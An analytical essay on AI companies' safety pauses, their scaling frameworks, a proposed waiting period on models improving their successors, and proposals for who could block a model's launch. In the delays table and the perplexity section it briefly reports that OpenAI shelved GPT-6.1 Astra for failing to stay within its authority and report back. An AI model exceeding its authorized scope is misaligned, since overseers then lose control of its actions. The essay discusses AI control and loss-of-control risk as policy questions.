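The pause did not affect products already on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept updating Fable and Mythos, releasing version 5.2 of each three weeks before the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer, describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve.

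The blog also objects that outsiders can't verify the training delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, made public on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. This is some independent evidence that Anthropic postponed something, but not that the postponement made the next model safer.

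### Late launches and late training

A launch delay and a training delay reduce different risks. Delaying a launch gives staff time to test the existing model and attack its safeguards, but thieves can still steal it and employees may already be using it. A training delay postpones those risks too, because the new model doesn't exist yet, but it also postpones testing and doesn't reduce the risks of a model that is about to ship.

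| Company and date | What it delayed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Slightly, for nearly a week of tests | Possible help with biological weapons |
| Anthropic, 2026 | General release of Mythos-level models | February to June | Hacking ability |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
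| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced | Safety and security work |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Staying in scope and reporting back |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Protection of weights, and alignment |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better safeguards |

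In the oldest case, Anthropic held a model back for safety review despite commercial pressure. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that safety staff warned Amodei shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company launched it.

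That test could have passed or failed, and under Anthropic's policy at the time, a bad result would have meant stronger safeguards or, if those weren't ready, a deliberately weakened model or a later launch. The open-ended pauses of 2026 are longer but less clearly defined. A chief executive can reasonably say a pause will last "until we are satisfied", but outsiders can't tell from that whether the company has met its own condition or lost patience.

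OpenAI's August pause shows why the debate over delays now covers training as well as release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A check just before launch comes too late to address those risks. Delaying a release can also set a lab back. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

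### Rules that loosen when rivals move ahead

Both companies' frameworks let competition affect how cautious they have to be. Anthropic promised in its first policy, published in September 2023, to hold back a model that was too risky until sufficient safeguards were in place. In the February 2026 rewrite, it dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

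Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that once a poorly protected model is available, an attacker can use that one, so strict safeguards elsewhere prevent less harm.

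OpenAI's conditions make its provision much harder to abuse than a general permission to keep up with rivals. But they still allow safeguards to weaken gradually if several companies adopt the same rule. Suppose a careful developer's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests, and a rival launches with safeguards that stop 80%. The careful developer could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then drops to 70%, the developer could fall to 75%. At each step, the developer could argue that it had added little to the existing risk, even though the total risk had grown.

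Neither provision stopped the delays of 2026. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. This is a fair argument for common rules, and also a warning that a company that has lost ground to competitors by pausing may be less willing to pause again.

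Companies can also remove a rule before it binds them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 launched with third-level protections in May 2025, Anthropic had not fully defined the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level, though not the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

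Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends commitments that companies can revise. He compares them to an early version of a product, which a company tests and improves. He argues that waiting for well-established methods could take decades, and that rigid rules written too soon could be badly designed. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the questions they left open.

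His argument justifies changes made because a company has learned something about the risk. It is much weaker when only the company's market position has changed. A promise to pause only while well ahead of competitors is least likely to apply when several companies are closely matched, which is when they have the strongest reason to cut corners.

### How a waiting period would work

Amodei wants a law that would bar a significantly more powerful model from helping to improve future models for an initial period of about 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait considerably, and the law would make narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

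The effect of the wait depends on how quickly models follow one another. Suppose a company finishes a significantly better model every 56 days, which was Anthropic's median release interval in the first half of 2026. With a 14-day wait, researchers can use each model for capability research for 42 days before its successor is ready. With a 60-day wait, the successor is finished four days before they can use the older model, so they are always at least one generation behind. With a 90-day wait, they are one or two generations behind.

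At that pace the rule slows research but doesn't stop it. It would matter much more if AI shortened the cycle to days. If each model has to help build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait allows four, however fast the models work. A 14-day wait allows 26, so Anthropic's own version would do little to stop a runaway process, although Amodei argues, according to The Straits Times, that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

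Enforcing the rule would be difficult because safety work and capability work overlap. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work, and that it has not said anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the model did. METR already has staff inside Anthropic, so an independent check would be feasible.

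Under the waiting period, a company could still sell a model on the day it finished training. Unless the law also covered customers, a rival could then use the new model in its own research while the developer had to wait.

### Who could stop a launch?

In June, Amodei had already called for the government to have the power to block models, in an essay published the day after Fable 5's launch. Until then, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had mainly supported transparency rules. It now proposed that qualified third parties be required to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. An agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block*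 quotes his comparison with "cars, airplanes, or drugs". Two days after the essay, the government stopped Anthropic's model, but it used export controls and published no test of what counted as unacceptable.

The proposals since then differ widely in how much power they would give an outsider.

| Proposal | Who could stop a launch | On what evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | A government agency | Mandatory third-party tests in four risk areas | Before release, or later by withdrawing the model |
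| White House Accord, September 2026 | Only the company | Its internal controls and an outside auditor's work | Whenever the company chooses |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | After a court hears the case |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | A government agency | Tests by the agency or licensed organisations, and capability thresholds | Before training or deployment |
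| OpenAI's thresholds, November 2026 | No enforcer named | Perplexity, other evaluations, and how well people can monitor the model | Before a developer passes each threshold |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who found a serious problem might persuade a board to act, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a board that disagreed could launch anyway.

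Illinois relies on audits too. According to The Decoder, the state's SB 315 is one of the transparency bills, along with the California and New York laws, that Anthropic backed before it asked for binding tests. An audit can reveal that a developer has not done what it promised, and expecting one may make the developer more careful. But an audit can stop a launch only if someone with the power to block the model receives the report in time and is willing to act on it.

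thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has the same doubt about mandatory risk assessments and tests. The major labs already test their models and invite outsiders to do so. What he can't see is who would decide whether the results were good enough, or how a law could prevent an uncooperative company from gaming the reports. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy.

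Amodei's November principles address part of that objection. They are risk assessments before training, internal use and release; mandatory testing and audits; embedded evaluators; the speed limit on self-improvement; and a brake on the most powerful models. For the brake, he considered limiting the computing power that companies use to develop new capabilities. He prefers "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety improves to match, as quoted in an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. An agency would set the thresholds.

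This outline is much stronger than the 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress the month before. According to Tech Trenches' description of the leaked text, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and could have obtained an order only for an imminent catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wrote in November that federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He added that obeying them should not protect companies from liability.

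OpenAI's proposal covers when to stop but leaves open who would enforce it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on the monitoring required before each threshold. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better. A model that gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter on average has a perplexity of 4.

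UA.News reports that Pachocki admitted labs calculate perplexity differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 4,096. If one model divides the sentence into six pieces, the average probability per piece (the geometric mean) is one quarter and its perplexity is 4. If the other divides it into four pieces, the average is one eighth and its perplexity is 8. The first model appears far better, although both predicted the sentence equally well. A regulator could correct for this by requiring a common method, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in staying within its authority, which no single number would measure.

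These powers would not have prevented most of the launch failures of 2025 and 2026. They target catastrophic risks, so an agency would have had no reason to examine Sora 2's copyright rule or the removal of GPT-4o. They might have changed the dispute over Fable 5. The government had tested that model before launch and raised no objection to the date, so under Amodei's principles an agency would probably have approved it. But when Amazon's jailbreak turned up, officials could have used an established procedure to reconsider the approval instead of issuing an export-control order.

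### Would caution hand the lead to rivals?

The most common objection to any delay is that competitors will use it to get ahead. Anthropic conceded the point in June, saying that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). A sceptic quoted by Scientific American that month thought an agreement would fail before it even involved China, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress in September, but the endorsement didn't commit him to slowing down.

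A law would solve this problem among American companies because it would delay them all. Six weeks is long compared with their leads over one another, which is why both Amodei and OpenAI want common rules. The delay is less serious in competition with China. If American companies lead by six to twelve months, which Amodei gives as the usual maximum, six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

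He also argues that the United States has other ways to preserve its lead, and thezvi says he backs three bills to that end, including one on chip security. If they worked, American developers could take more care with less risk to that lead. But a permanent system of tests and waits differs from a single short delay, because the losses would add up if every model took an extra six weeks and Chinese developers faced no similar rule.

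Anthropic's share price is little help in judging the cost of the delay. The shares rose sharply on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

### Slow agencies and favoured incumbents

An agency that can't keep up with releases may be as bad as none. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He argues for acting sooner, but even if Congress created an agency quickly, the agency could still take months to review each model.

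The effect of a deadline would depend largely on what happened when the agency missed it. If a model still had to wait for approval, understaffing could block safe products indefinitely. Automatic approval would avoid that, but an overworked agency would then let through the models it had examined least. A fixed deadline might also lead to the rushed final decisions that Carpenter and colleagues suspected at the FDA. One compromise would let the agency extend a review once, for a stated reason and a limited time.

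Another objection is that established companies can afford to comply with rules that challengers can't. Tech Trenches argues that government testing, an embedded evaluator and a long wait are manageable for a company that has just raised $81 billion, while a lab trying to reach the frontier would have to bear the same costs with far less money. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competition.

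Anthropic's June framework would exempt most small companies. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Universities and young companies would fall well below those limits, but the framework would cover a serious challenger, which might have to spend a billion dollars on research before it had many customers. So the objection has some force for the few companies that could threaten the leaders, though their models are also the ones that might be dangerous.

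According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture for another reason. He says real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is public. His point is less reassuring because the October draft reached the public through a leak.

### Critics who want more

Other critics think Amodei's plan would leave the industry far too free. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), says nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The length of the waiting period partly supports his view, since even 60 days would leave researchers with a model only about one generation old.

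Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project oppose approving models one by one. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict what a model might do, so regulators could end up approving dangerous work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation exists.

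Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi finds the safety argument weak, since Amodei explains neither why he is confident nor how he would discover that he was wrong. The objection about unreliable tests is hard to answer, but it also applies to the present system, in which companies rely on the same tests and nobody else can block a release.

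Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. The October draft is the only federal bill he says the company has supported, and it contained little of what Amodei now recommends. To test the company's commitment, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon as calls for restrictions grow, so the company may have to answer before long.
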